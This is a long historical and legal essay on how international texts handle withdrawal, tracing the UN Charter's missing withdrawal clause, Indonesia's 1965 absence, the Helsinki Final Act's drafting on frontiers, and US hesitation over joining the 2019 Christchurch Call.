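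Costa Rica and Brazil gave notice of withdrawal from the League in the 1920s. Japan followed in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria, then Germany in October and Italy in 1937. By the early 1940s more than a dozen members had given notice. The notice period worked in that it was clear Japan remained a member until March 1935. The requirement that members fulfil their obligations before leaving failed, because the League let Japan leave even though it had plainly broken the Covenant in Manchuria.

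### From Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drew up the first outline of the new organisation in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Their proposals did not mention withdrawal. According to *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960), an article in a Malayan law review, the four governments acknowledged that the omission was deliberate. The U.S. State Department discussed withdrawal with Latin American envoys in January 1945, and the subject then came before the membership committee at San Francisco.

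Uruguay and a few other delegations wanted every state to be a member, with no choice about joining or leaving. Others answered that nobody could force a sovereign nation to stay. Many delegations also doubted that they could get permanent membership ratified at home, and it would have left members stuck with any amendments they had opposed. The committee dropped the Uruguayan proposal.

The sources disagree about what delegates thought the law would be if the Charter had no withdrawal clause. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* reports that all of them expected members to have a right to leave unless the text took it away. But Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, cites a subcommittee that reported unanimously that members should not have such a right. These accounts are partly compatible, because the first concerns what the law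 would be and the second what it ought to be. Schwelb adds that none of the three powers, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, was entirely consistent.

On 23 May the committee approved a statement, proposed by the American congressman Charles Eaton, that the Charter should neither permit nor prohibit withdrawal. The question came back in June because of the rules on amendments. An amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them have approved it and two-thirds, including every permanent member of the Security Council, have ratified it. A small country could therefore be bound by a change it had rejected, while the United States could not. Ecuador, for one, changed its position on withdrawal for this reason.

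The Americans would not give up their veto over amendments. Their adviser Hamilton Fish Armstrong told a subcommittee that the United States would not ratify the Charter if a later conference could change the great powers' responsibilities. The Senate's power over treaties therefore contributed to the demand for a right to withdraw, because the veto the Americans thought they needed for ratification left the smaller states exposed.

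### The American delegation changes its mind

According to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), the delegation agreed on 8 June to keep withdrawal out of the Charter and to expand Eaton's statement with a few words on amendments. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on the delegation, opposed a clause allowing withdrawal only over unacceptable amendments because it would let other countries leave but not the United States. He wanted either a complete withdrawal clause or none.

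By the next morning most of the US delegation favoured a complete withdrawal clause. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, had asked for a provision in the Charter itself, and the Americans did not understand why. The British opposed a general clause but would accept a sentence about amendments. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record the arguments on both sides.

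Senator Tom Connally argued that a member that did not want to belong would be of little help, and that if a statement in a committee report had the same effect as a clause, the clause might as well go in the Charter. Vandenberg thought the omission looked like a confession of instability. To show how it would sound in public, he read out a draft statement by the Belgian senator Henri Rolin, theatrically enough to win applause. Connally pointed out that Vandenberg had been urging the Russians to accept the same draft the night before.

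Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's chief planner for the Charter, believed that any withdrawal clause would weaken the organisation, though he called Rolin's draft "a monstrosity". He also saw less need for one than in the League's time, because the new organisation could act against non-members too, so a state would gain less by leaving. Dulles, then an adviser to the delegation, wanted states to be able to leave only on adequate grounds, such as the organisation failing to keep the peace or becoming oppressive. He doubted the League's simple wording could convey this.

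The State Department's legal adviser, Green Hackworth, asked who would decide whether a state's grounds for withdrawing were adequate. Dulles thought this irrelevant, because a state could always leave unless the others were prepared to use force. Pasvolsky said the organisation should suspend or expel a state that stopped cooperating, and Hackworth replied that the state would still be out of the organisation.

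Dulles also noted that the United States Constitution had no provision on withdrawal, and asked whether anyone thought it a pusillanimous document for that reason. The precedent was a strange one because eleven states had tried to leave the Union, the country had fought a civil war over it, and the Supreme Court had held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that Texas never validly left.

The US delegation asked for a draft withdrawal clause, but President Truman, who would have had to approve it, had already said he opposed one. The final Charter includes a procedure for expelling members but none for withdrawal.

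### The interpretive statement and its legal weight

In place of a clause, the conference put an explanation on record. The committee "deems" it the highest duty of members to continue cooperating. If a member nevertheless feels constrained to leave "because of exceptional circumstances", then "it is not the purpose of the Organization to compel that Member to continue". The statement goes on to describe three situations:

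- The organisation proves unable to keep the peace, or can do so only at the expense of law and justice.
- An amendment changes a member's rights and obligations, and the member did not agree to it and cannot accept it.
- An amendment wins the necessary majority but then fails to obtain the ratifications it needs.

The final text kept Rolin's warning about an organisation "deceiving the hopes of humanity" almost word for word but dropped his rebuke to members who desert their ideals. The result gave most delegations something they could use at home. Vandenberg and Connally could assure the Senate that the United States was free to leave, and governments that feared a repeat of the 1930s could say that the Charter did not provide for withdrawal. The day before the signing, the Soviet delegate told the conference's ninth plenary meeting that withdrawal was an attribute of state sovereignty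 in any case.

The statement is in the conference record, not the Charter, and Connally doubted that it would have any legal validity. Scholars later disagreed about this. The jurist Hans Kelsen held that a statement outside the treaty could not create a right to leave. Schwelb, surveying the literature, offers an argument on Kelsen's side. New members must accept the Charter's obligations, so it could be claimed that a state cannot unilaterally repudiate them. The international lawyers Georg Schwarzenberger and Fernand Dehousse treated the statement as part of the UN's legal order.

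The second view is more convincing, at least for the founding members. Their delegates approved the statement together with the Charter, so it is good evidence of what they meant by leaving the clause out. Governments that joined later never approved the statement, although they could easily have read it.

### Indonesia's absence, 1965 to 1966

Nobody tested the arrangement until January 1965, when President Sukarno told a crowd in a Jakarta stadium that Indonesia was leaving. Time noted that no country had done so in the UN's nineteen years. Damanik (1988) explains in *Indonesia's withdrawal from the United Nations* that Sukarno withdrew because Malaysia had taken a seat on the Security Council. He regarded Malaysia as a British creation and was waging an undeclared war against it.

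The UN circulated Indonesia's formal letter on 21 January. Secretary-General U Thant answered it five weeks later in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1965 from the Secretary-General* (1965). He wrote that the Charter did not provide for the situation, recalled the San Francisco statement, and hoped that Indonesia would in time resume full cooperation. He did not say whether Indonesia was still a member. Britain, whose troops were defending Malaysia, wrote in March that the dispute was not an exceptional circumstance that could justify leaving. No UN body ruled on the matter, so Hackworth's question about who would judge a member's reasons remained unanswered.

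A failed coup in October 1965 brought the army to power in Jakarta, and the new leaders ended the conflict with Malaysia. On 19 September 1966 they announced by telegram that Indonesia would "resume full cooperation". Nine days later the president of the General Assembly proposed treating Indonesia's absence as a pause in cooperation, during which "the bond of membership has continued". Nobody objected on the record, and Indonesia took its seat, though Schwelb mentions press reports of earlier resistance. A new application would have needed the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The Assembly then set a reduced contribution for the two years of absence, which it could hardly have asked of a non-member.

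Popular accounts such as Seasia's *Indonesia the first and only country that ever quit the united nation* (2025) still count this as a withdrawal, but the UN officially does not. The missing clause made a smooth return possible, but for twenty months nobody could say with authority whether Indonesia was a member. Under the League's rule, notice given in January 1965 would have taken effect in January 1967, so Indonesia could have cancelled it in September 1966 without its membership ever being in doubt.

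### Article 56 and North Korea

In 1945 there was no agreed rule on leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. As late as 1961, a rapporteur of the Institute of International Law, a learned society, proposed that a state could at any time leave a general multilateral treaty that lacked such a clause. Rolin, by then a member of the Institute, argued against him and cited the San Francisco arrangement as evidence.

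Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adopted the stricter view that a party may not leave a treaty that has no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. It makes exceptions where the parties are shown to have intended to allow withdrawal, or where the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, as with many alliances. A party relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The convention does not itself apply to earlier treaties such as the Charter, but under its test the San Francisco statement would supply the evidence that the parties intended to allow withdrawal.

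North Korea joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause, in 1981. In August 1997, days after a UN human rights subcommission criticised its record, it gave notice that it was leaving. The secretary-general replied that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained why in its *General Comment No. 26* that autumn. The drafters had deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, since they had allowed states to leave the covenant's optional protocol on individual complaints, and a convention on racial discrimination adopted a year earlier also had such a clause. The nature of the treaty did not imply a right to leave either, because the rights in it belong to the people living in a country and stay with them when the government changes. North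 Korea submitted its next report within three years, and in 2001 its delegation answered the committee's questions in Geneva.

The two omissions had different legal effects because the Charter's drafters had recorded that a member might leave, while the covenant's drafters had left signs that a party could not. The practical outcome was much the same. Each government announced its departure, the UN avoided treating it as final, and the government came back.

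### When the text is not binding

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to treaties. A political commitment does not legally need a withdrawal clause, and neither does a company's voluntary pledge unless the company has also made a contract. This is the usual explanation for why so few declarations have one.

But a withdrawal clause does more than give permission to leave. The League's clause also fixed a notice period and a date on which membership ended. Both are useful in any text, binding or not, if others rely on its signatories. If several governments each promise not to do something first, the promises protect them only if they would learn in time that one of them had changed its mind.

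Without a withdrawal clause, there is also no agreed way to tell a signatory that has left from one that is breaking its word. A new government may ignore its predecessor's signature and never say so. Companies have rewritten their pledges while remaining on the list of signatories. A signatory can answer criticism of its conduct by saying it no longer takes part, or criticism of its leaving by saying it never announced a withdrawal. In Indonesia's case the Assembly could at least settle the question afterwards, but most declarations have no body that could do so.

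There are two objections to including a withdrawal clause, neither very strong. Such clauses are typical of treaties, so adding one may create doubt about whether the text binds. Pasvolsky's worry also applies, because a declaration that explains how to leave may look half-hearted on the day of signing. But ministries often write into non-binding memoranda that a participant may discontinue its participation and should try to give the others some months' warning. Such a sentence is no more enforceable than the rest of the document, but it makes clear what a signatory is expected to do before leaving.

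## The Helsinki Final Act of 1975

On 1 August 1975, in Helsinki, the leaders of thirty-five states signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. It is probably the best-known agreement between governments that is openly not a treaty. The signatories were the United States, Canada and almost every state in Europe, from the Soviet Union to San Marino; only Albania chose to stay away.

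The conference took nearly three years. Preparatory talks outside Helsinki fixed the agenda between November 1972 and June 1973, and in September 1973 more than 400 delegates began drafting in Geneva. Hakkarainen, in *A State of Peace in Europe*, counts 2,341 official meetings before the delegates finished in July 1975. They sorted the subjects into "baskets". The first covered security, including ten principles for relations between states. The second covered economic and scientific cooperation, and the third covered humanitarian matters such as family reunification and access to foreign news.

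The Soviet Union had proposed a European security conference in 1954, according to American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014). It mainly wanted the other states to confirm the frontiers left by the Second World War. Western governments were wary, and British intelligence regarded the renewed proposal of 1969 as "an instrument of propaganda", according to a chronology from King's College London. In return for a conference, the West asked for a "basket" of humanitarian provisions, but it did not always press hard for them. In October 1974 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that he had instructed his delegation to do nothing further on these provisions.

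### Not eligible for registration

In one of its last clauses, the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe asks the Finnish government to send the text to the UN secretary-general for circulation, and adds that it is "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 covers every treaty and international agreement that a UN member concludes, so this implies that the Act is neither.

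The clause is indirect because the delegations disagreed about saying so outright. Schachter reports in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the United States and other Western governments attached great importance to the point, but the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit sentence. Finland instead put the wording in its covering letter, which followed drafts negotiated by the major governments. It explained there that the Act could not be registered as it could "were it a matter of a treaty or an international agreement".

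Schachter does not give the objectors' reasons, but two of the objectors had addressed such texts at the 1969 Vienna conference on the law of treaties. The Soviet delegate argued that the Yalta and Potsdam agreements created rights and obligations. The Swiss legal adviser thought that international law governed even political declarations and gentlemen's agreements. Moscow also had an obvious interest in making the frontier provisions look as firm as possible.

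Like the clause on registration, the Act's wording also suggests that it is not legally binding. The signatories are called "participating States", and their commitments use the verb "will". Under the tenth principle, they "conform with" their legal obligations and "furthermore pay due regard to and implement" the Act, which separates the Act from those obligations. *Soft Law* (Thürer, 2009) adds that no state ratified the Act, even where the constitution requires ratification for treaties, and that the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, called it a "moral commitment" in Helsinki.

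A non-binding text was convenient for several governments. President Gerald Ford did not have to take it to the Senate. West Germany did not have to accept anything resembling a peace treaty, which the wartime Allies had never concluded with Germany. Its government also avoided needing an act of parliament, which the West German constitution requires for any treaty that regulates political relations. Opponents could have challenged such an act in court, as they had done two years earlier.

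### What the West German court had forbidden

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, called on the whole German people to complete the country's unity. In December 1972 West Germany nevertheless signed the Basic Treaty with East Germany, in which the two states agreed to deal with each other as equals and affirmed that the border between them was inviolable. The state of Bavaria asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down the law approving the treaty.

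On 31 July 1973, between the opening of the conference and the start of drafting in Geneva, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the treaty, but only as the judges interpreted it. The judgment, *East-West Basic Treaty* (1973), bars every constitutional organ from abandoning the restoration of national unity as a political goal. It also bars the Federal Republic from giving up a legal title that could help it towards reunification, or from helping to create one that others could hold against it. A government may put off pressing a claim if it judges the time is wrong, but it may not surrender the claim in law.

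The judges thought it went "without saying" that confirming a border did not prevent a later change by mutual agreement. They also insisted that West Germany must remain free to admit any other part of Germany that chose to join under Article 23 of the Basic Law, without a treaty partner's permission.

Finally, the judges argued that East Germany had to accept this interpretation. It had known about the pending case and the court's powers before the treaty took effect, and West Germany had repeatedly reminded it that the Basic Law limited what West Germany could agree to in the treaty. This is close to the reasoning behind Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. East Germany's position differed from Cameroon's over the Maroua Declaration because West Germany had warned it.

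The second prohibition hardly affected the Final Act, because a non-binding declaration creates no legal title. The first was harder to avoid, because a government can abandon a political goal in a declaration as easily as in a treaty. West Germany could promise to respect existing frontiers, but could not sign a declaration that treated them as final.

West German diplomats had introduced the idea of a sentence on changing frontiers to their allies in February 1972, before the judgment. When Bonn accepted Europe's existing frontiers in the Moscow Treaty of 1970, it delivered a separate "letter on German unity" stating that it still aimed at reunification, and it sent East Germany a similar letter before signing the Basic Treaty. West German officials feared that the thirty-five states at the conference would repeat the promise about frontiers but not the letter, so they wanted the reservation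 in the common text.

In June 1974 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his American, British and French colleagues that no government in Bonn could sign a text that did not clearly address peaceful change, even if it wanted to. This perhaps overstated the law, since the court thought it obvious that change by agreement was possible. But the court's judgment bound only German authorities, so a Soviet diplomat could still cite an unqualified promise as proof that Bonn had renounced reunification. Bavaria might well have gone back to the court.

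### Two commas

The sentence first appeared in an agreed draft on 5 April 1974, and it left West Germany isolated. The subcommittee on principles had registered it on a separate sheet, to be placed in one of the ten principles later, so diplomats called it the "floating sentence". Bonn had accepted the wording as part of the principle on inviolable frontiers. But when the sentence stood alone, the word "only" seemed to make international law an extra condition, which Moscow could use to argue that even an agreed frontier change was unlawful.

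Hakkarainen traces the versions through the West German archives. All of them concern what the participating states "consider" about "their frontiers".

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| April 1974 | Geneva subcommittee | can be "changed only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement" |
| July 1974 | Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state | "in accordance with international law" moves to the start of the sentence, and "only" disappears |
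| September 1974 | Andrei Gromyko, Soviet foreign minister | can be "changed, in accordance with international law, only through peaceful means and by agreement" |
| January 1975 | United States | the states "consider in accordance with international law" that frontiers can be changed |
| February 1975 | Gromyko | can be "changed in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement" |
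| Late February 1975 | West Germany | the same, with a comma after "changed" |

West German lawyers had a rule of thumb that the earlier the sentence on changing frontiers mentioned international law, the better for them. The comma after "international law" also mattered. Without it, a change has to be "in accordance with international law" as well as peaceful and agreed. With a comma on each side, the phrase reads as a remark that such changes are lawful. The Soviet Union accepted the comma on 1 March 1975, and the American delegation registered the final text on 17 March.

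The Americans did most of the talking to Moscow, although Kissinger found the details "totally ridiculous". The head of the West German delegation, Klaus Blech, explained the arrangement over lunch to his East German counterpart, Siegfried Bock, who recorded the conversation in *Notes on a Conversation with the Head of the FRG's Delegation* (Wilson Center, 1974). Bock remarked that only West Germany cared about the sentence. Blech agreed but said Washington had a large interest in not straining relations with its allies. His confidence was not entirely justified, since the previous month American officials had called it an "accident" that they had presented the formula as their own, and British diplomats had complained of West Germany's "erratic and sudden changes of direction".

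The two sides also disagreed about where to put the sentence. Bonn wanted it in the third principle, on the inviolability of frontiers, as a direct qualification. Gromyko refused, but would allow it in the first principle, on sovereign equality, where it is now listed among the rights of every state. The West German political director, Günther van Well, worried that Moscow could then claim that the principle on frontiers took precedence over the sentence, because lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one.

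Van Well raised the problem with Kissinger in Bavaria on 6 July 1974. According to the American record of the meeting, he asked for a clause giving all the principles equal value. Kissinger did not want to go back to the Russians with another change to the sentence, but he offered to support such a clause in the tenth principle. The signed Act includes a clause after the tenth principle under which the states interpret each principle "taking into account the others".

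### Saving clauses and separate statements

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still held rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, dating from Germany's defeat in 1945. Neither German state could sign these rights away, and the Western powers did not want to weaken them by accident. They worried that East Germany might use the principle of sovereignty to obstruct their access to West Berlin. In June 1974 the American, British, French and West German foreign ministers declared that the Act must not affect four-power rights "in any way".

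The Act does not mention Berlin or the four powers. In a saving clause after the tenth principle, the participating states note that the declaration "does not affect their rights and obligations", nor the corresponding treaties, agreements and arrangements. This wording is general enough that the Soviet Union did not have to concede in the Act that Germany was still under special supervision.

Throughout the Geneva talks, Moscow also sought a saving clause, a reference to each country's sovereignty and domestic legislation at the start of the humanitarian basket. Hakkarainen concludes that this would have made the rest of the basket void, since Soviet law controlled foreign travel and the press. The signatories eventually used the first principle to recognise each state's right to determine its own "laws and regulations". But the tenth principle repeats the phrase in a sentence that calls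 on states to obey international law and implement the Act, so a government could not use its own laws as a complete excuse.

The European Community's nine members also could not make every pledge in the economic basket on their own, because they had handed much of their trade policy to the Community, which was not a participating state. Prime Minister Aldo Moro therefore signed both for Italy and as president of the Community's Council.

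Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had no seat at the conference. The Soviet Union had annexed them in 1940, and the United States had never recognised the annexations. Many Americans of Baltic descent feared that a promise to respect "the frontiers of all States in Europe" would amount to recognition. A week before the signing, Ford told a group of Americans of Eastern European descent that the policy of non-recognition had not changed and that the conference would not affect it. American officials could also point to the saving clause and to the fourth principle's ban on recognising territory taken by force, although it is unclear whether that ban applies to the 1940 annexations.

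Schmidt put the West German interpretation on record in his speech at Helsinki. He said that frontiers were inviolable, "but one must be able to change them by peaceful means and by agreement", and that his country still worked for a peace in which the German nation would regain its unity. He had won a sentence on peaceful change in the Act, so Bonn could quote the Act itself and no longer needed a letter. The Christian Democratic opposition was not persuaded and asked the government not to sign.

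### Meetings, publication and the Helsinki groups

No court or committee could rule on breaches of the Act. Some West German officials had wanted a permanent body, and Egon Bahr, the architect of Bonn's eastern policy, hoped to put it in West Berlin. But according to an American memorandum, Genscher's predecessor, Walter Scheel, told Kissinger that he did not want a "European court of appeal" that would let the Soviet Union interfere permanently in Western Europe. By early 1974 none of the Western governments favoured a permanent political body. They settled for a meeting in Belgrade in 1977, where the participants would hold "a thorough exchange of views" on how they had implemented the Act, then decide on further meetings.

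At Belgrade the American delegation named individual Soviet and Czechoslovak prisoners. The Soviet delegation called this interference in internal affairs, which the sixth principle rules out. The concluding document of March 1978 did not mention human rights, but it set a date for the next meeting. Long sessions followed in Madrid (1980–83) and Vienna (1986–89), and each had to end by consensus. This gave the West some leverage, because the Soviet Union wanted agreements on disarmament and trade from the same meetings.

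The Act also required each participating state to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". The main Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The seventh principle confirms the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others in Moscow acted on theirs by founding a group to monitor Soviet compliance. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. Their reports reached Western embassies and a commission that the US Congress had set up in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Act. American delegates used such material at the follow-up meetings. In East Germany, people who wanted to emigrate began citing Helsinki in their applications.

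### How much did it change?

American Diplomacy credits the human rights provisions with "profound change in the Soviet Union". Dodis, the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents, considers that the process contributed significantly to the peaceful end of the Cold War. A column in The Hill quotes William Hyland, a former American official, as saying that if the Soviet empire began to crack at any one point, "it was at Helsinki". These judgments were made with hindsight, and the sequence of events does not fully fit them.

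Repression in the Soviet Union became harsher after 1975. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 arrests and forced emigration had left the Moscow group with three active members, and it disbanded. Conditions improved only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his reasons for reform included a failing economy, the cost of the arms race and the war in Afghanistan. If the Act had been the main cause of the improvement, one would expect to see some in its first ten years.

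Activists also cited other texts. Soviet dissidents had been demanding since 1965 that the state obey its own constitution. The Czechoslovak manifesto Charter 77 invoked Helsinki but relied just as much on the two UN human rights covenants, which were binding treaties. When Polish strikers won the right to free trade unions in 1980, their agreement with the government cited conventions of the International Labour Organization.

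The Act gave scattered activists a common name and a regular audience abroad, and it forced Soviet diplomats to discuss their treatment every few years. This probably helped individual prisoners, including Orlov, whom Gorbachev allowed to leave for the United States in 1986. The Act didn't bring Soviet reformers to power, but it gave them arguments to use once they were in office.

The effect on Germany is easier to trace. In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked Gorbachev whether, under the Helsinki principles, a united Germany could choose its own alliance. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of his advisers. The first principle includes the right to belong to alliances, directly after the sentence allowing frontiers to change. That October East Germany joined the Federal Republic under Article 23 of the Basic Law, the route that the Constitutional Court had insisted on keeping open, and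 the border disappeared peacefully and by agreement. Reunification resulted from the collapse of the East German government and Soviet consent, not from that sentence, but the sentence meant that nobody could call reunification a breach of the Final Act.

### Punishing a member

The Act contains no procedure for leaving or for expelling anyone. The conference made decisions by consensus, so a state accused of breaking its promises could veto any response. This veto began to matter when Yugoslavia broke up. In January 1992 the participants agreed that in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations they could act without the consent of the state concerned, but only through steps outside its territory.

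They used the rule in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Belgrade retaliated the following summer by refusing to extend the mandate of the conference's observers in Kosovo and two other regions unless it got its seat back, and the observers had to leave. Yugoslavia returned only in November 2000, after the fall of Slobodan Milošević, and had to join as a new participant. By then the conference had become a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

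The rule did not work against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It removes the accused state's vote but not its allies' votes, and Belarus would have blocked a suspension. Russia kept its seat and used its own veto to end the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine. That December Poland, which was hosting the annual meeting of foreign ministers, refused to let Sergei Lavrov into the country. Russia's permanent representative to the OSCE attended instead.

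## The Christchurch Call of 2019 and the American right to free speech

New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May 2019. It is a short text in which both governments and internet companies make promises about terrorist and violent extremist material online, whereas only governments signed the Helsinki Final Act. The United States declined to join, citing freedom of speech, but joined two years later with a statement that it would keep to its Constitution.

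The Call takes its name from the New Zealand city where an Australian white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques on 15 March 2019. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes from a head-mounted camera, and users uploaded and shared the footage millions of times. According to MediaPost, New Zealand's Chief Censor classified the video and the killer's manifesto as objectionable within days, which made it a crime there to possess or distribute either. A Christchurch businessman who shared the video went to prison for 21 months.

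The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, wanted an international response, and her office began work on one in early April. According to InternetNZ's *Reporting back*, an informal advisory group discussed early on how attempts to regulate the internet can also restrict lawful speech. New Zealand and France drafted the text in consultation with the big American platforms, and many civil society groups felt excluded. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies adopted it in May. The companies included Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon.

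### Twenty-five promises

The text of the Christchurch Call describes its contents as "collective, voluntary commitments". Governments make five of them, companies seven, and both together thirteen.

The governments make mostly general promises. They pledge to strengthen their societies against extremist ideas, encourage ethical reporting of attacks, and enforce "applicable laws" that prohibit terrorist and violent extremist content. They also pledge to "consider appropriate action" to prevent the use of online services to spread such content, and the Call lists regulation as only one example.

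Companies make more specific promises. They pledge to try to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, and to remove it immediately and permanently when they find it. They also pledge to give users a way to appeal, reduce the risks of livestreaming, review algorithms that steer users towards extremist content, and regularly publish figures on what they remove. They promise to work together too, for instance by expanding the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017.

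Governments and companies jointly promised to develop tools to detect and remove the content, help smaller platforms, cooperate with the police, and prepare a coordinated response for the hours after an attack.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that the state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manifesto, or praise for a massacre that has already happened, rarely meets that test. In 2010 the court refused to create a new exception for videos of animal cruelty, so it would probably not create one for the Christchurch video either.

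With a few exceptions, an American law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws pass. European judges apply the easier test of whether a restriction is proportionate, and *Limits to Terror Speech in the UK and USA* (2020) finds them especially deferential to the state in terrorism cases. It gives the example of *Leroy v. France*, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine on a cartoonist who had celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. An American court would almost certainly have thrown the case out.

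The First Amendment's protection has some gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet*, it is unsettled how far the amendment protects foreigners who post from abroad, as the Christchurch gunman did. But Americans who repost or watch the material have rights of their own. The government can also prosecute speech made in coordination with a foreign organisation it has designated as terrorist. That power helps against the Islamic State but is of little use against a lone white supremacist.

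The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Facebook can still delete whatever it likes. Politicians have therefore long pressed the platforms to remove speech that the government cannot ban, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2008, Senator Joe Lieberman wrote to YouTube asking it to take down all videos featuring Islamist terrorist groups. Officials may make such requests but may not back them with threats, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The line between a request and a threat is often unclear, so joint promises by governments and companies are probably harder for Washington to make than promises by governments alone.

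| Promise | Who makes it | Difficulty for the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce "applicable laws" against the content | Governments | Small, since few American laws apply |
| "Consider appropriate action", perhaps regulation | Governments | Small, since it can consider regulation and reject it |
| Remove the content immediately and permanently | Companies | None, unless officials coerce the companies |
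| Develop tools to detect and remove the content | Both | It may fund the tools but could not compel their use |
| Respond together after an attack | Both | It may share information, but pressure to delete posts could be unlawful |

### The refusal of 2019

On the day of the launch, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy praised the Call but declined to join it, according to The Hill's *White House won't endorse global call to fight online extremism*. CNN's *Trump administration declines to join Christchurch Call to Action* (2019) quotes the office as saying that the United States supported the "overall goals" but was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement". The office added that the best weapon against terrorist speech was "productive speech", meaning credible alternative narratives. TRT World's *Tech giants vow to step up fight against online extremism* reports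 that President Emmanuel Macron of France called the expression of support progress.

Officials told The Washington Post of "constitutional concerns" without identifying the passages that caused them. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) argues that a close reading of the text does not support those concerns. Eric Rosand, a former State Department lawyer, agreed in Just Security's *Christchurch Calls and Washington Isn’t Answering* (2019), writing that signing would not have triggered any action by the United States because the text is non-binding and merely asks governments to "consider" acting. If the lawyers did have objections, small changes could have met them. In 2005, Tony Blair wanted the UN Security Council to oblige every country to act against incitement to terrorism, but he settled for a softer resolution to accommodate the First Amendment.

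Rosand's argument is convincing on the governments' own promises but weaker on the joint ones. If a platform deleted an American's lawful post after Washington had promised to work with it on removals, the user could argue that the government was partly responsible for the deletion. Such a claim would be hard to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that two states and several users lacked standing to sue over official contacts with platforms, because they had not shown that these contacts were likely to cause them harm. But a cautious government lawyer in 2019 could not have known that the Court would rule this way.

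The United States also had political reasons for refusing. Rosand suspected that the administration was less interested in far-right terrorism than in the Islamist kind, though this was only an inference from Donald Trump's other remarks. On the day of the Paris launch, the White House opened an online form where Americans could report social media companies for political bias. The administration was accusing the platforms of deleting too much, so it had little reason to endorse a text that urged them to delete more.

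### Joining with a reservation in 2021

On 7 May 2021, under President Joe Biden, the United States announced that it would join the Christchurch Call. In *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Psaki applauded the Call's language on human rights and freedom of expression. She added that, as a member, the country would do nothing to infringe the First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and association, or people's reasonable expectations of privacy.

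When the United States joined the Call, the text was the same one, with 25 commitments, that The Spinoff's *The Christchurch call* (2019) had printed the day after the launch. The First Amendment had not changed either. The only differences were a new president and a short statement beside the text, and the Trump administration could have issued such a statement in 2019. The constitutional objection was therefore a reason to join with care, but it cannot fully explain the refusal.

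West Germany had likewise put its reading of the frontier provisions on record at Helsinki in 1975, although it also got a sentence into the common text. The closer precedents are American. Just Security's *Terrorism and Other Dangerous Online Content*, written two months before the announcement, describes how the United States joined the UN convention on racial discrimination, which requires states to criminalise the spread of racist ideas. The Clinton administration told the Senate that this requirement was inconsistent with the First Amendment, and the United States entered a reservation. It then urged other countries to join the treaty without asking them to follow American free speech rules. According to the article, Washington has sometimes stayed out of such texts altogether, as with a 2020 UN resolution against glorifying Nazism. The GWU Program on Extremism found the 2019 decision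 "relatively unsurprising" given a history of abstention, but the government had a choice, since it had also joined such a text with a reservation.

Psaki's statement was mainly useful politically. She told Americans that the Call would not lead to censorship and told the other signatories not to expect American laws on extremist content. Unlike a treaty reservation, her statement did not change what the United States legally owed, because the Call imposed no legal duties. The government also did not need to announce that it would obey its own constitution. The treaty reservations name the articles concerned, but Psaki did not say which of the 25 commitments the United States might be unable to carry out in full.

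Joining the Call changed little in practice. In the New Zealand Government's *PM Spokesperson Comment On US Joining The Christchurch Call*, Ardern's spokesperson said the United States had been a constructive partner on many related issues since the launch, and called the announcement a "formalisation of that relationship".

### Human rights and a free internet

The Call's most general saving clause comes before the promises. All action "must be consistent with principles of a free, open and secure internet" and must not compromise human rights, including freedom of expression. None of the promises uses a verb as strong as "must". Narrower saving clauses follow, under which governments will enforce their laws in line with international human rights law, companies will remove content in line with human rights, and information exchanges will follow data protection rules.

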